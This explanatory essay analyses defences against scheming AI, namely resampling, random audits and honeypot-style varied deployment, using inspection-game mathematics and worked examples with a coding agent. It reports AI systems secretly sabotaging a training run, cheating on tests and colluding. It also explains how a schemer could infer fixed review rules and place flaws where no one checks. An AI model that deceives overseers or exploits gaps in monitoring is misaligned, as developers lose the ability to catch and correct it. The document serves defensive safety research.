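# Resampling, random audits and varied deployment as defences against scheming AI

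## What is a scheming AI, and what would make it uncertain?

A scheming AI is one that behaves well to gain or keep the chance to pursue hidden aims later. Good conduct is weak evidence that an AI is honest, because a scheming AI may do exactly the same work as an honest one for months. Some defences therefore make the AI unsure of things it would need to know before acting, instead of trying to change its aims. It may not know whether a harmful step will take effect, whether anyone will look at it, or whether an opportunity to cause harm is real or a test.

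*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that understands how its developers train it and performs well in training specifically so that it, or other AIs, will have power later. Such an AI must know that it is a model in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the current episode, which is the period over which training pushes it to do well. It must also believe that performing well now will eventually give it, or other AIs, more power to achieve its goals.

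Very many goals could lead an AI to that judgement, because whatever it wants, it can reason that it will get more of it by coming through training with its goals intact. Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Training may keep changing the AI's goals however well it performs, which would defeat the purpose of scheming, and training may penalise the extra effort of constantly reasoning about when to defect. His estimate, which he said came from his gut, was a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed AI somewhat better than humans, trained by the standard methods of the time, would be performing well in substantial part to gain power later.

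Later writers use the word more loosely. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with no mention of training, and Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, define it similarly. The forum essay *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* explains why it matters whether an AI schemes in training or in its later behaviour. Its author tentatively guesses that about 60% of AIs that scheme in training would never act on it, and that about half of all AIs that eventually act as schemers would not have schemed in training. A defence that operates while the AI is at work has to cope with any AI that acts, whether or not it schemed in training.

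Current systems show some elements of scheming. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes "sparks of scheming" in GLM-5.3, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It reports behaviour such as an attempt to steer training and covert underperformance on safety research, but nothing coherent or insidious enough to count as full scheming. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a key input to a training run with zeros, let the run look successful, and admitted it only when asked directly. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that behaviour in tests like these may not occur in real use.

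### What the AI must estimate before acting

Consider a software company that runs a coding agent on 5,000 tasks a day. The agent reads a request, edits files, runs tests and submits a change, which goes live after an automatic check. Suppose the agent has a hidden aim that would be served by a flaw in the code that controls who can log in.

In a later essay, Carlsmith treats this sort of decision as a comparison between the AI's best rogue option and its best option within the rules. He gives the example of an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her choice depends on how much she could gain, how likely she is to succeed, how she feels about the steps along the way, what would happen if she failed, and how content she is with the honest alternative.

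The most obvious uncertainty for the coding agent is whether the flaw would work at all. Tests may catch it, or an engineer may rewrite the file next week. Poor odds of success weaken the motive to scheme in the first place. Carlsmith compares this to how a prison's security affects whether inmates bother to plan an escape.

Sabotage can succeed and still be detected. Detection loses the AI more than that one attempt, because the company would probably withdraw the agent, and its researchers would have what Carlsmith describes as direct evidence of scheming and a real case to study.

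A scheming AI also has to decide how long to wait. Next year the company may let the agent approve its own changes, and an AI with vast aims loses little by waiting for that. Carlsmith imagines an AI that could make a dozen paperclips before its developers caught and modified it, but 10<sup>70</sup> after a successful takeover. For that AI, even a slim chance of takeover makes waiting worthwhile. But an AI that cares only about the next six months gains nothing from an opportunity that comes in a year. And an AI that waits too long spends that time doing useful work for the people who are trying to contain it, so it can strike too late as well as too early.

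### Why the same prompt can yield different actions

Some uncertainty exists before anyone designs a defence, because a language model's output depends partly on chance. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how probability is spread across the tokens. At zero the software always takes the most probable token (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2026), and higher settings give unlikely tokens a better chance.

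In an agent, one token can redirect a whole task. Suppose a model investigating a bug gives 70% to a word that points to the login code and 30% to a word that points to the session code. The draw decides which file the agent opens. The file's contents then influence its next step, so two runs that draw different words drift further apart. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six coding set-ups on the same tasks. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and reached fundamentally different solutions. Results varied even at temperature zero, which fits Hydari and Iqbal's point that the way servers group requests and round numbers can shift the probabilities slightly.

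An agent whose actions are sampled can still behave consistently. If the model puts 99.9% of its probability on one course of action, nearly all of a thousand samples will follow it. The quantity that matters for a harmful act is its *recurrence rate*, *p*, the probability that a fresh sample from the same situation contains the act.

### Premeditated and opportunistic attacks

A *premeditated attack* is a harmful act that the AI planned before the situation arose, so it would choose the act nearly every time that situation came up, and *p* is close to 1. An *opportunistic attack* is a harmful act prompted by an opportunity the AI happens to come across, which it may or may not act on in a given run.

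Now suppose the coding agent intends to weaken the login code whenever that looks safe, but has no plan for how or when. It gets a routine request to update the login library and slips in a flaw. The agent had the aim before the request but chose the particular act afterwards, so the attack partly fits both definitions. Running the situation a hundred times would show which fits better. If the agent searches every task for openings and this one is obvious, the flaw may appear in 95 runs, and the attack is premeditated for practical purposes. If the agent sees the opening only when it happens to read a certain configuration file, the flaw may appear in ten. The same agent, with the same intention, can therefore fit either definition depending on the situation. When history and frequency disagree, frequency is the better guide for a defender, because the chance that a fresh sample contains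 the attack depends on how often the AI attacks in that situation, not on when it first thought of doing so.

An act can also be unplanned and still recur, as Ghosh (2026) shows in *Truthgate*, though with a small sample and a single repeat. Ghosh gave coding agents tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Ghosh describes most of the resulting behaviour as opportunistic, and it was hardly scheming, since the agents disclosed the trick in all 55 cheating runs when asked for a final report. Yet when Ghosh ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 a second time on 20 of the tasks, with the same prompt, it cheated again on all six tasks where it had cheated before, and on four others.

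### Three ways to make it uncertain

*Resampling* means having the model produce its next action again from the same starting point, before anything is carried out. When the coding agent submits an odd-looking change that touches login permissions, the company's software sets the change aside, restores the original files and request, and asks for another. If the agent came up with the change by chance, it may well not do so again. The agent also cannot count on its first draft taking effect.

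With *random audits*, the company selects a share of the day's outputs at random, called the *audit rate*, *a*, and has engineers or a second AI review them closely. At an audit rate of 2%, the reviewers see 100 of the 5,000 changes. The method is useful because it doesn't depend on prior suspicion, which a skilled saboteur would try not to arouse.

*Varied deployment* changes the agent's tasks and surroundings so that it cannot tell tests from real use. The company might copy its real code, add what looks like a chance to weaken the login system, and mix this task in with ordinary ones. *AutoHoney*, a 2026 paper, describes an automated pipeline that places such traps in production codebases instead of artificial test settings. Carlsmith favours these traps even where they catch no schemers, because having to check every opportunity for signs of a trap takes effort and makes a schemer worse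 at its ordinary work. How well the method works depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

### Preventing, detecting and deterring

A defence can stop a harmful act from taking effect, reveal that the AI attempted one, or persuade the AI not to try. People often credit a measure with all three when it does only one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) separates the first two, contrasting monitors that stop an agent before it can cause harm with the work of understanding what happened after an incident. Resampling mainly prevents harm. If the second draft is clean and the company uses it, the flaw never goes live, even if nobody learns that the first draft was sabotage. An audit of live changes mainly detects sabotage. It comes too late to stop the flaw from going live, but the company can then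 repair the code and withdraw the agent.

The *detection rate*, *d*, is the probability that a check recognises a harmful action as harmful. The *false alarm rate*, *f*, is the probability that it flags a harmless one. In Ghosh's experiment an AI judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, so on those runs *d* was 100% and *f* was about 2.5%. The cheats were obvious, so this value of *d* overstates how good the judge is at detection. The value of *f* depends on what counts as harmless. In three of the five flagged runs the agent had adapted its code to fit a faulty test, and in the other two it had tried to install software.

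With 5,000 tasks a day, an *f* of 2.5% would mean about 125 false alarms daily. False alarms, extra drafts and reviewers' hours are all part of the *usefulness cost*, which is the work, time, money or quality lost when a defence is applied to a model that isn't scheming. The company incurs this cost every day, whether or not its agent is scheming.

Deterrence works only if the AI believes it runs a risk and changes its conduct because of that belief. An AI that thinks nobody reads the audits, or that doesn't care about getting caught, will not be deterred. The other two effects don't depend on what the AI believes. A discarded draft does no harm, and an auditor who reads the right file may find the flaw in it even if the AI has never heard of audits.

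In Ghosh's experiments, telling a current model that it would be monitored reduced cheating, but the notices may have worked as reminders of a rule rather than through fear of detection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks, and on only 8 when it was told in one added sentence that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. It cheated on only 1 when it was instead instructed not to special-case tests, with no mention of an observer. In a further trial, Ghosh offered the model a second command line, falsely described as unrecorded. A model held back by fear of detection should have moved its cheating there, but none of the four remaining cheats went through it.

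Other experiments are even less encouraging. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that telling agents about monitoring reduced their collusion only marginally, and that collusion rose in one condition where the agents learned their thoughts would be monitored. Ruan and colleagues, who tested older models across 400 scenarios, found that monitoring actions alone increased scheming in several of them. None of these studies tested a patient schemer with much to lose, the kind of AI that deterrence should work best on. For now, a company would be unwise to rely on a defence that works only by deterrence.

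### Randomness and secrecy

Suppose the company reviews every change to the login code, reviews nothing else, and tells no one. The rule works as long as the agent doesn't know about it. But the agent reads the company's files all day, including the reviewers' comments. Once it infers the rule, it can put its flaw in the installation scripts, which are never reviewed, and the company will keep paying for reviews that find nothing.

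Random selection still works after this kind of exposure. If the company announces that it audits 2% of changes, an agent that has read the announcement still cannot tell whether its next change will be audited. Game theorists call a plan with fixed odds a mixed strategy. Only the outcome of each draw has to stay hidden, and only until the agent has submitted its work, which the company can ensure by drawing afterwards. The draw must also be unpredictable, because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, anyone who fixes the starting state of a computer's random number generator can reproduce its sequence.

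Varied deployment includes both traps and honest tests. Carlsmith distinguishes the two by whether they have to fool the AI. Traps do, but an honest test might simply give the AI a secure and well-resourced environment in which it may prefer to pursue its true goals openly. A trap can still work after a public announcement that one in ten opportunities to misbehave is fake, but not if a telltale sign, such as a file date or a turn of phrase, lets the AI identify the fake one.

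## Why does a random defence do better than a fixed one?

A random defence does better than a fixed one against an attacker that can watch the defence and adapt to it. The standard analysis comes from arms control, where an inspector faces a state that may want to cheat. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) analysed the case where the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from a military assembly line or tremors that could be secret nuclear tests.

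von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restated and extended the model. The game runs over a fixed number of periods, and the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. In each period the inspector decides whether to spend an inspection while the violator decides whether to break the rules, and neither knows what the other has just chosen. The violator then sees whether the inspector came, so it always knows how many inspections remain. An inspector who is present during a violation catches it with certainty, which ends the game. An inspector who stays away learns nothing.

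### Two periods, one inspection

The smallest case has two periods, one inspection and a violator that intends to violate at most once. The violator gets 1 if it succeeds, −1 if the inspector catches it, and 0 if it never violates. The inspector's payoffs are the negatives of these, so the game is zero-sum.

If an inspector announces which of two periods a visit will fall in, the violator acts in the other and gets a payoff of 1. Keeping the date secret does no better once the violator can predict it from the inspector's habits.

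Now suppose the inspector comes in period 1 with probability *x* and otherwise saves the inspection for period 2. If the violator acts in period 1, it loses 1 with probability *x* and gains 1 with probability 1 − *x*, an average of 1 − 2*x*. If it waits, then with probability *x* the inspector uses up the inspection in period 1, and the violator acts safely in period 2 and gains 1. With probability 1 − *x* the inspector is certain to inspect in period 2, so the violator stays honest and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth *x* on average.

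| Chance of inspecting in period 1 | Violator acts at once | Violator waits | Its better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The inspector wants the figure in the last column to be as small as possible. Raising *x* makes acting at once less attractive and waiting more attractive, and the two are equal when 1 − 2*x* = *x*. That gives *x* = 1/3 and leaves the violator with a gain of 1/3. The inspector still makes at most one visit, but the violator's gain has fallen by two thirds.

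The violator has to randomise too, because if it always acted in period 1, the inspector would always visit then. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its plan alone, the violator acts in period 1 with probability 1/3. The inspector then loses 1/3 on average whether it visits early or late.

An even split gives the violator 1/2, because the violator can see when the inspection has been used. If it could not see that, an even split would be right and would hold it to 0, since it would face a 50% risk of being caught in either period. Tossing a fresh coin in each period to decide whether to inspect also holds the violator to 0, even when it sees everything, because what happened in period 1 reveals nothing about period 2. The inspector still makes one visit on average, but must be ready to make two, which happens a quarter of the time.

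The software company with 5,000 changes a day can have the same problem. Suppose it reviews exactly 100 of them and the coding agent can read the reviewers' comments as they appear. If the agent has counted 100 reviewed changes by mid-afternoon, it can infer that nobody will review the evening's work. The company can prevent this by giving each change an independent 2% chance of review, or by waiting until after the last change of the day to choose which 100 to review.

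### More periods and larger penalties

Randomness helps less when inspections are scarce. With one inspection for ten periods, von Stengel's formula gives each of the first nine periods a 1/11 probability of being inspected and the last a 2/11 probability. The violator's average gain is then 9/11, or about 0.82, which is close to the 1 it would get if the inspection date were announced. The gain falls to 0.64 with two inspections and to 0.20 with five.

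A heavier penalty can partly make up for a shortage of inspections. With ten periods and one inspection, raising the penalty from 1 to 20 cuts the violator's average gain from 0.82 to 0.30. If capture ends the game with no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of inspection dates equally likely, which is ordinary random sampling. The violator's average gain then equals the share of periods without an inspection. An AI that expects the company to replace it next month anyway may be close to this case, because it would lose little by being withdrawn.

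von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards. A state might steal nuclear material in stages, for example, with the largest reward for the theft that completes a bomb. The inspector's best odds turn out to depend only on how many periods and inspections remain. They don't depend on how many violations the other side intends, or on whether one has already succeeded. That is convenient for an inspector who never finds out what happened in the periods without a visit.

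The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, which may not be true for AI. Withdrawing the coding agent is the same penalty whether it has planted a harmless-looking first piece of a plan or the last piece that makes the plan work. With a flat penalty, the best odds would depend on how far the plan had progressed, which the company doesn't know.

### Publishing the odds and committing to them

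The inspector in the two-period game can publish the odds of 1/3 without losing anything. At those odds the violator gets 1/3 from acting at once and 1/3 from waiting, so knowing the odds doesn't help it choose.

In a zero-sum game, the inspector gains nothing by announcing the odds first. Most real inspections aren't zero-sum, because the inspector would rather there were no violation than catch one. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a successful violation and 1/2 from a caught one, while the violator's payoffs stay as they were. If the inspector can't commit to odds in advance, the violator acts in period 1 with probability 2/3, and the inspector loses 2/3 on average.

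Now suppose the inspector announces a 1/3 chance of a visit in period 1 and cannot back out. The violator is indifferent between acting and waiting, and a chance very slightly above 1/3 makes waiting strictly better, so it waits. The inspector then loses only if the visit happens in period 1, because that leaves period 2 open. This happens one time in three, so the inspector's average loss drops from 2/3 to 1/3, while the violator still gets 1/3.

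von Stengel, who builds on earlier work by Michael Maschler, proves this for any number of periods. A violator that believes the announced odds obeys the rules for as long as any inspection remains, and breaks them once there are none. The inspector needs some device that takes the decision away, such as a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. An inspector who was free to reconsider would see a well-behaved violator, skip the visit to save the inspection, and so give the violator a reason to act.

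### Airport patrols

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using random schedules in August 2007. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and attackers could study the patrols before choosing a target. The police had previously alternated checkpoints, using one on one day and leaving it idle the next, and an observer could learn this pattern. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the scheduling program that replaced it.

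A small game shows the advantage of committing first. A leader chooses A or B, and a follower chooses C or D.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | leader 2, follower 1 | leader 4, follower 0 |
| Leader plays B | leader 1, follower 0 | leader 3, follower 2 |

The leader gets more from A than from B whatever the follower does. Without a commitment, the follower expects A and answers with C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower switches to D and the leader gets 3. Committing to an even mix of A and B gives the leader an average of 3.5, because the follower still prefers D. The follower keeps choosing D until the chance of A passes two thirds, so the leader can raise the average to about 3.67.

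At the airport, the police set the odds of each patrol schedule first, and the attacker responds. ARMOR starts from estimates of what each possible attack would be worth to the police and to several kinds of attacker. It then calculates which odds are best for the police if the attacker knows them, and uses those odds to pick each schedule at random. In an example with two valuable roads and one minor one, and enough officers for two checkpoints, a likely plan would cover both valuable roads 70% of the time and each other pair 15% of the time. Officers could override a schedule when they had specific intelligence, and the program warned them if an override departed too far from the calculated odds.

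The odds given to each option matter a great deal. When Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules for dog patrols with schedules that gave every option equal odds, three dog teams under ARMOR scored better than six under equal odds. On one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. Pita and colleagues calculated these scores from the program's own estimates, so the comparison measures the benefit of weighting only if those estimates are right. There is less evidence from the field. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment and that the arrests may not be due to the schedule.

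The software company should give riskier changes a higher chance of being audited, while leaving every change some chance. If the odds were equal, it would audit spelling corrections as often as changes to the login code.

### When predictable checks do better

Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational Enforcement*, find that fixed dates are best in a different situation. A regulator oversees a firm that has to comply with a standard over a long period. The firm's effort makes compliance more likely, but random shocks can cause a lapse, which lasts until a later shock. The firm knows whether it is complying and reports this to the regulator, which can check only by paying for an inspection. In the best arrangement, the regulator inspects at regular intervals while the firm reports compliance, and fines the firm without inspecting while it admits to a lapse.

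Fixed dates do better in this model because the regulator can't commit to carrying out inspections. A regulator who trusts the firm is tempted to skip a visit to save its cost. If the dates are random, the firm can't tell whether the regulator skipped an inspection or none was due. If the date is fixed, the firm notices a missed inspection, concludes that oversight has lapsed and stops making an effort. The regulator keeps to the schedule to avoid that.

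Wagner and Knoepfle show that the ranking reverses when the inspector can commit to a policy, and inspections at a constant random rate then cost less than regular ones. The firm faces some chance of a visit at every moment. It also has less reason to hide a lapse and hope to recover before the next inspection, because it doesn't know when that will be. Known dates encourage firms to time their effort around inspections. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that nursing homes in the United States slacken after an inspection and increase their effort as the next one approaches.

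A defender who lacks commitment can sometimes create it. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan inspections and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the federal supervisor schedules the audits and the Bundesbank performs them. An inspector with a large pool of firms can also sample a fixed share of them and publish the results. Anyone can then see whether the total number of inspections has fallen, but no firm can predict when it will be inspected. The software company could do this with its 5,000 changes a day, but it would be harder for a company whose AI completes three large projects a year.

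Regular inspections also depend on evidence that lasts. A review on Friday can find a flaw that the coding agent planted on Tuesday if the flaw is still there, but it may find no trace of a password that the agent read on Tuesday and passed to someone else. If every inspection revealed everything since the last one, knowing the date wouldn't help a cheat avoid detection, though the inspector might still arrive after the damage was done. The company's audits don't reveal everything, because reviewers don't go back later to changes they skipped.

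Even with complete evidence, timing can matter if misconduct affects how long the arrangement lasts. Take a contractor who faces an inspection every ten weeks on average. Suppose first that the job is maintenance, and that neglect causes a visible breakdown at a rate of 0.2 a week. A breakdown ends the contract. If inspection dates are fixed, a contractor who starts neglecting the job just after an inspection has only about a 14% chance of reaching the next one before a breakdown. If inspections come at random at the same average rate, the chance that one arrives before the breakdown is 33%, so random inspections deter neglect more strongly.

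Now suppose that the contractor is building something, that honest work completes it at a rate of 0.2 a week, and that an idle contractor never finishes. Idleness then lasts ten weeks on average before an inspection reveals it, whether the dates are fixed or random. Fixed dates are better here because they require fewer inspections. Honest contractors usually finish before a fixed date arrives, so the inspector makes only about 0.16 visits per honest project, against 0.5 with random dates. A coding agent that keeps a login system running is closer to the maintenance case. But if it plants a flaw that causes no visible trouble, the arrangement lasts as long as it would with honest work, and this argument favours neither kind of schedule.

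Predictable checks can also be better when the defender has very little capacity. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argues this for school tests by comparing them to speed traps. Suppose there are 100 miles of road, enough police to cover ten of them, and a fine of $100. If the police choose their miles at random, speeding on any given mile carries an expected fine of $10. Drivers who gain $5 a mile from speeding will then slow down everywhere, so the police should keep their locations secret. Drivers who gain $20 a mile will speed everywhere unless the police announce their ten miles, in which case they will slow down there. Random placement is therefore better only when the expected fine exceeds the gain from speeding. By the same logic, Lazear recommends telling students who find learning difficult exactly what the test will cover.

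If 2% audits are too rare to deter the agent, the company may do better to review every change to the login system, the most dangerous part of the code, and tell the agent it is doing so. That would keep flaws out of the login system but leave the rest of the code exposed.

Whether to randomise also depends on how detection improves with effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* considers an inspector who must cover two sites and may miss a violation at either. If each extra hour of effort improves detection more than the one before, the inspector should put all the effort into one site, chosen at random. If each extra hour adds less, a fixed split between the sites is better.

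Suppose a reviewer has ten hours to check two large changes. If the reviewer finds a flaw 30% of the time with five hours on a change and 90% of the time with ten, spending all ten hours on one change picked at random gives a flaw in either change a 45% chance of being found, compared with 30% if the reviewer splits the time evenly. If the rates are instead 70% and 80%, splitting the time is better, with a 70% chance compared with 40% for the random pick.

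### What randomness cannot do

Random selection moves inspections around without adding any. With 100 reviews for 5,000 changes, average coverage is 2% however the company chooses what to review. If it switches from reviewing only login changes to drawing evenly from all changes, coverage of the installation scripts rises from zero to 2%, while coverage of the login code falls to 2%. The company accepts weaker protection for the login code so that an attacker can't count on any part of the code going unreviewed.

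That trade is worthwhile only against an attacker that adapts. If the violator in the two-period game picks its period by tossing a coin, the inspector catches it half the time under any schedule. An opportunistic attack may resemble this, since the AI may never have considered which changes the company reviews. Against such an AI, the company does best to review the changes most likely to cause harm, even if that makes its reviews predictable. Random selection is more useful against a premeditated attack, where the AI has had time to look for gaps in the reviews.

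Randomness also doesn't make the inspector any better at recognising harm. In ARMOR, the chance of catching an attacker at a checkpoint is an input to the program, based partly on how heavy the traffic is. In von Stengel's game, an inspector who is present always detects a violation, and von Stengel leaves missed violations and false alarms as possible extensions.

In the two-period game, random inspection helps much less if the inspector often misses violations. Suppose the inspector recognises a violation only with probability *d*, the detection rate, and a missed violation counts as a success. If *d* is at least 1/2 and the inspector uses the best odds, the violator gains 1/(1 + 2*d*) on average, which is 0.33 against a perfect inspector and 0.50 against one who misses half. Below that the gain is 1 − *d*, so a violator facing an inspector who recognises one violation in ten gains 0.90,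 almost as much as if the inspection date were announced. If the company's reviewers can't recognise the flaw in the login code, they will approve it even when the draw selects it.

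## What does it achieve to draw a suspicious action again?

Suppose the company's automatic check flags a change to the login code before it goes live. In the simplest form of resampling, the company discards the change, has the coding agent write it again, and uses the new version without checking it. How much harm this prevents depends on the detection rate *d* and on the recurrence rate *p*, the chance that a fresh sample contains the attack.

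With no defence, a harmful change goes live with probability *p*. With one replacement, a harmful change can go live in two ways. The first draft may be harmful and the check may miss it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*). Or the check may flag a harmful first draft and the agent may write another harmful one, with probability *p* × *d* × *p*. These sum to *p*[1 − *d*(1 − *p*)], so the probability of harm falls by the fraction *d*(1 − *p*).

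If the check recognises 60% of harmful changes, replacement removes 57% of the harm at *p* = 0.05, 30% at *p* = 0.5 and none at *p* = 1. An opportunistic attack rarely turns up twice in a row, so the replacement is nearly always clean. A premeditated attack comes back in every draft, so even a perfect check would only lead the company to replace one sabotaged draft with another.

False alarms reduce the benefit slightly. When the check flags a harmless draft, the company discards it and gives the agent another chance to attack. With false alarms included, harm falls by a fraction (*d* − *f*)(1 − *p*), where *f* is the false alarm rate. At *f* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.05, the reduction is 55% instead of 57%.

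Putting an average value of *p* into this formula overstates the reduction when *p* varies between tasks. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of attacking on each of 90 tasks and is certain to attack on another ten. The average is 14.5%, for which the formula gives a reduction of 51%. The true reduction is 18%, because ten of the 14.5 expected harmful drafts come from tasks where drawing again achieves nothing.

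The same thing happens with ordinary mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A company that knows only how often its agent misbehaves overall can't tell how much resampling will help, and would have to run the agent repeatedly in individual situations to find out.

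### Extra samples as evidence

The company can also use extra samples to learn about the agent, without deploying any of them. It holds back the original change, draws a few more, and runs the check on all of them. If the check flags any sample, the company stops the task and investigates.

Recurrence helps the company here, because each harmful sample gives the check another chance to catch the agent. If every sample is harmful and the check's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *k* samples is 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *d* = 0.6, that is 60% for one sample, 84% for two and 94% for three. The chance of a false alarm on an honest agent also rises, to 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about 6% with *f* = 0.02 and three samples. If the company drew three samples for all 5,000 changes a day, it would get about 294 false alarms instead of 100, and it would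 have to pay for the extra samples.

The table compares the two uses at *d* = 0.6. The middle column ignores false alarms. The last column assumes that the original draft was harmful and includes false alarms on harmless samples at *f* = 0.02.

| Recurrence rate *p* | Harm removed by one unchecked replacement | Chance of a flag on the harmful draft or on either of two extra samples |
|---|---|---|
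| 0.05 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 81% |
| 1 | 0% | 94% |

Checking the original draft alone gives a 60% chance of catching the attack. Two extra samples add only 4 percentage points if the agent would rarely repeat the attack, but 34 points if it would always repeat it.

Part of that gain comes from a lower threshold for stopping, since one bad-looking sample out of three is enough. The company could also have lowered the threshold for a single draft. Suppose the check gives each draft a score, and the scores of harmless and harmful drafts follow bell curves of equal width. A check on one draft, with its threshold lowered until it raised false alarms 6% of the time, would then catch 77% of attacks. Three samples catch 94%, so the extra samples do add information.

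Averaging the three scores would work even better against premeditated attacks, catching 97% of them with a 2% false-alarm rate. But if only the original draft is harmful, averaging catches 24%, compared with 60% from checking the original alone, because the two clean samples lower the average. Averaging therefore relies on the attack being premeditated, so requiring only one flag is safer when the company doesn't know which sort of attack to expect.

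*Ctrl-Z* (Bhatt et al., 2025) reports that a defence combining resampling with other checks cut the success rate of attacks from 58% to 7%, while reducing usefulness by 5%. *Retrying vs Resampling in AI Control* (Lucassen and Kaufman, 2026) tested much stronger models and found that the gain depends on how the defender uses the extra samples.

The company could compare the samples with each other to look for attacks, even without knowing what a harmful change looks like. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this approach to find false statements in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They drew ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. A wide spread was a fairly good sign that the model's answer was wrong. But they say the method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently,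 such as misconceptions picked up in training. Similarly, comparing ten samples of code would expose a flaw that appears in only one of them, but would miss a flaw that appears in all ten because it would look like the normal way to write the code.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly such comparisons fail. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. For errors that varied between samples, the spread-based method gave a wrong answer a higher error score than a right one 82% to 92% of the time. For self-consistent errors, it did so only 36% to 54% of the time, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. These were honest mistakes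 on trivia and science questions, so they are only an analogy for sabotage, but the statistical problem is the same.

### When the check repeats its own mistakes

The 94% figure assumes that missing the attack in one sample doesn't make the check more likely to miss it in the next. This assumption is often false. A reviewer who has never heard of a certain kind of vulnerability will overlook it in every version of the code.

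In the extreme case, the check always flags 60% of the attacks an agent might plan and never flags the other 40%. Its detection rate is still 0.6, but the chance of a flag stays at 60% whether the company draws three samples or 300. In a milder case, the check flags half of the attacks 90% of the time per sample and the other half 30% of the time, so three samples give an 83% chance of a flag. Similarly, if false alarms always come from the same few requests, perhaps because those requests mention passwords, the false alarm rate stays at 2% however many samples the company draws. With correlated errors, three samples therefore give a detection rate between 60% and 94% and a false alarm rate between 2% and 6%.

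Iyengar found that AI judges' mistakes on maths problems were strongly correlated. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third fooled at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judgement with the majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, since the majority mostly repeated the common mistake. On graduate-level science questions, it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The judges in those tests looked at the same answer repeatedly, whereas resampling produces a differently worded draft each time, which may give the check a better chance of noticing something it missed before.

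The detection rate *d* can also change with the model. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming problems, using a basic set of tests as the check and a much larger set to establish which programs were correct. The basic tests caught 98.5% of the weakest model's faulty programs, but only 69% of GPT-4o's. A company that measured *d* on one coding agent should therefore measure it again when it upgrades to another. It should also expect a lower figure against deliberate sabotage, since none of the models in this comparison was trying to hide its faults.

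### Redrawing until something passes

Many coding systems respond to a failed check by asking for new drafts until one passes. That is reasonable when failures are honest mistakes, but it lets a scheming AI keep trying until an attack gets through.

On each try, a harmful draft passes with probability *p*(1 − *d*) and a harmless one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). If the company never gives up, the chance that it ends up using a harmful draft is

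*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

This is the counterpart of a formula Iyengar proves for the chance of ending up with a correct answer. The next table gives the chance that a harmful change goes live under four policies, again with *d* = 0.6 and no false alarms.

| Recurrence rate *p* | No defence | One unchecked replacement | Redraw until a draft passes | Stop at the first flag |
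|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 29% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

At *p* = 1 every draft is harmful, so unless the check is perfect, redrawing eventually lets a harmful one through. The probability of this is 40% on the first try, 78% within three tries and over 99% within ten. Stopping at the first flag keeps it at 40%. At *p* = 0.05, stopping reduces harm barely more than redrawing does, and the company loses a task it could have completed.

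A compromise is to redraw once, check the new draft, and stop if the check flags it too. If the check's errors are independent and *f* = 0.02, two flags in a row are about 150 times as likely at *p* = 1 as at *p* = 0.05, so a second flag is a good reason to suspect premeditation. But at *p* = 1, the chance that a harmful change goes live is 64% with one redraw, compared with 40% if the company stops at the first flag.

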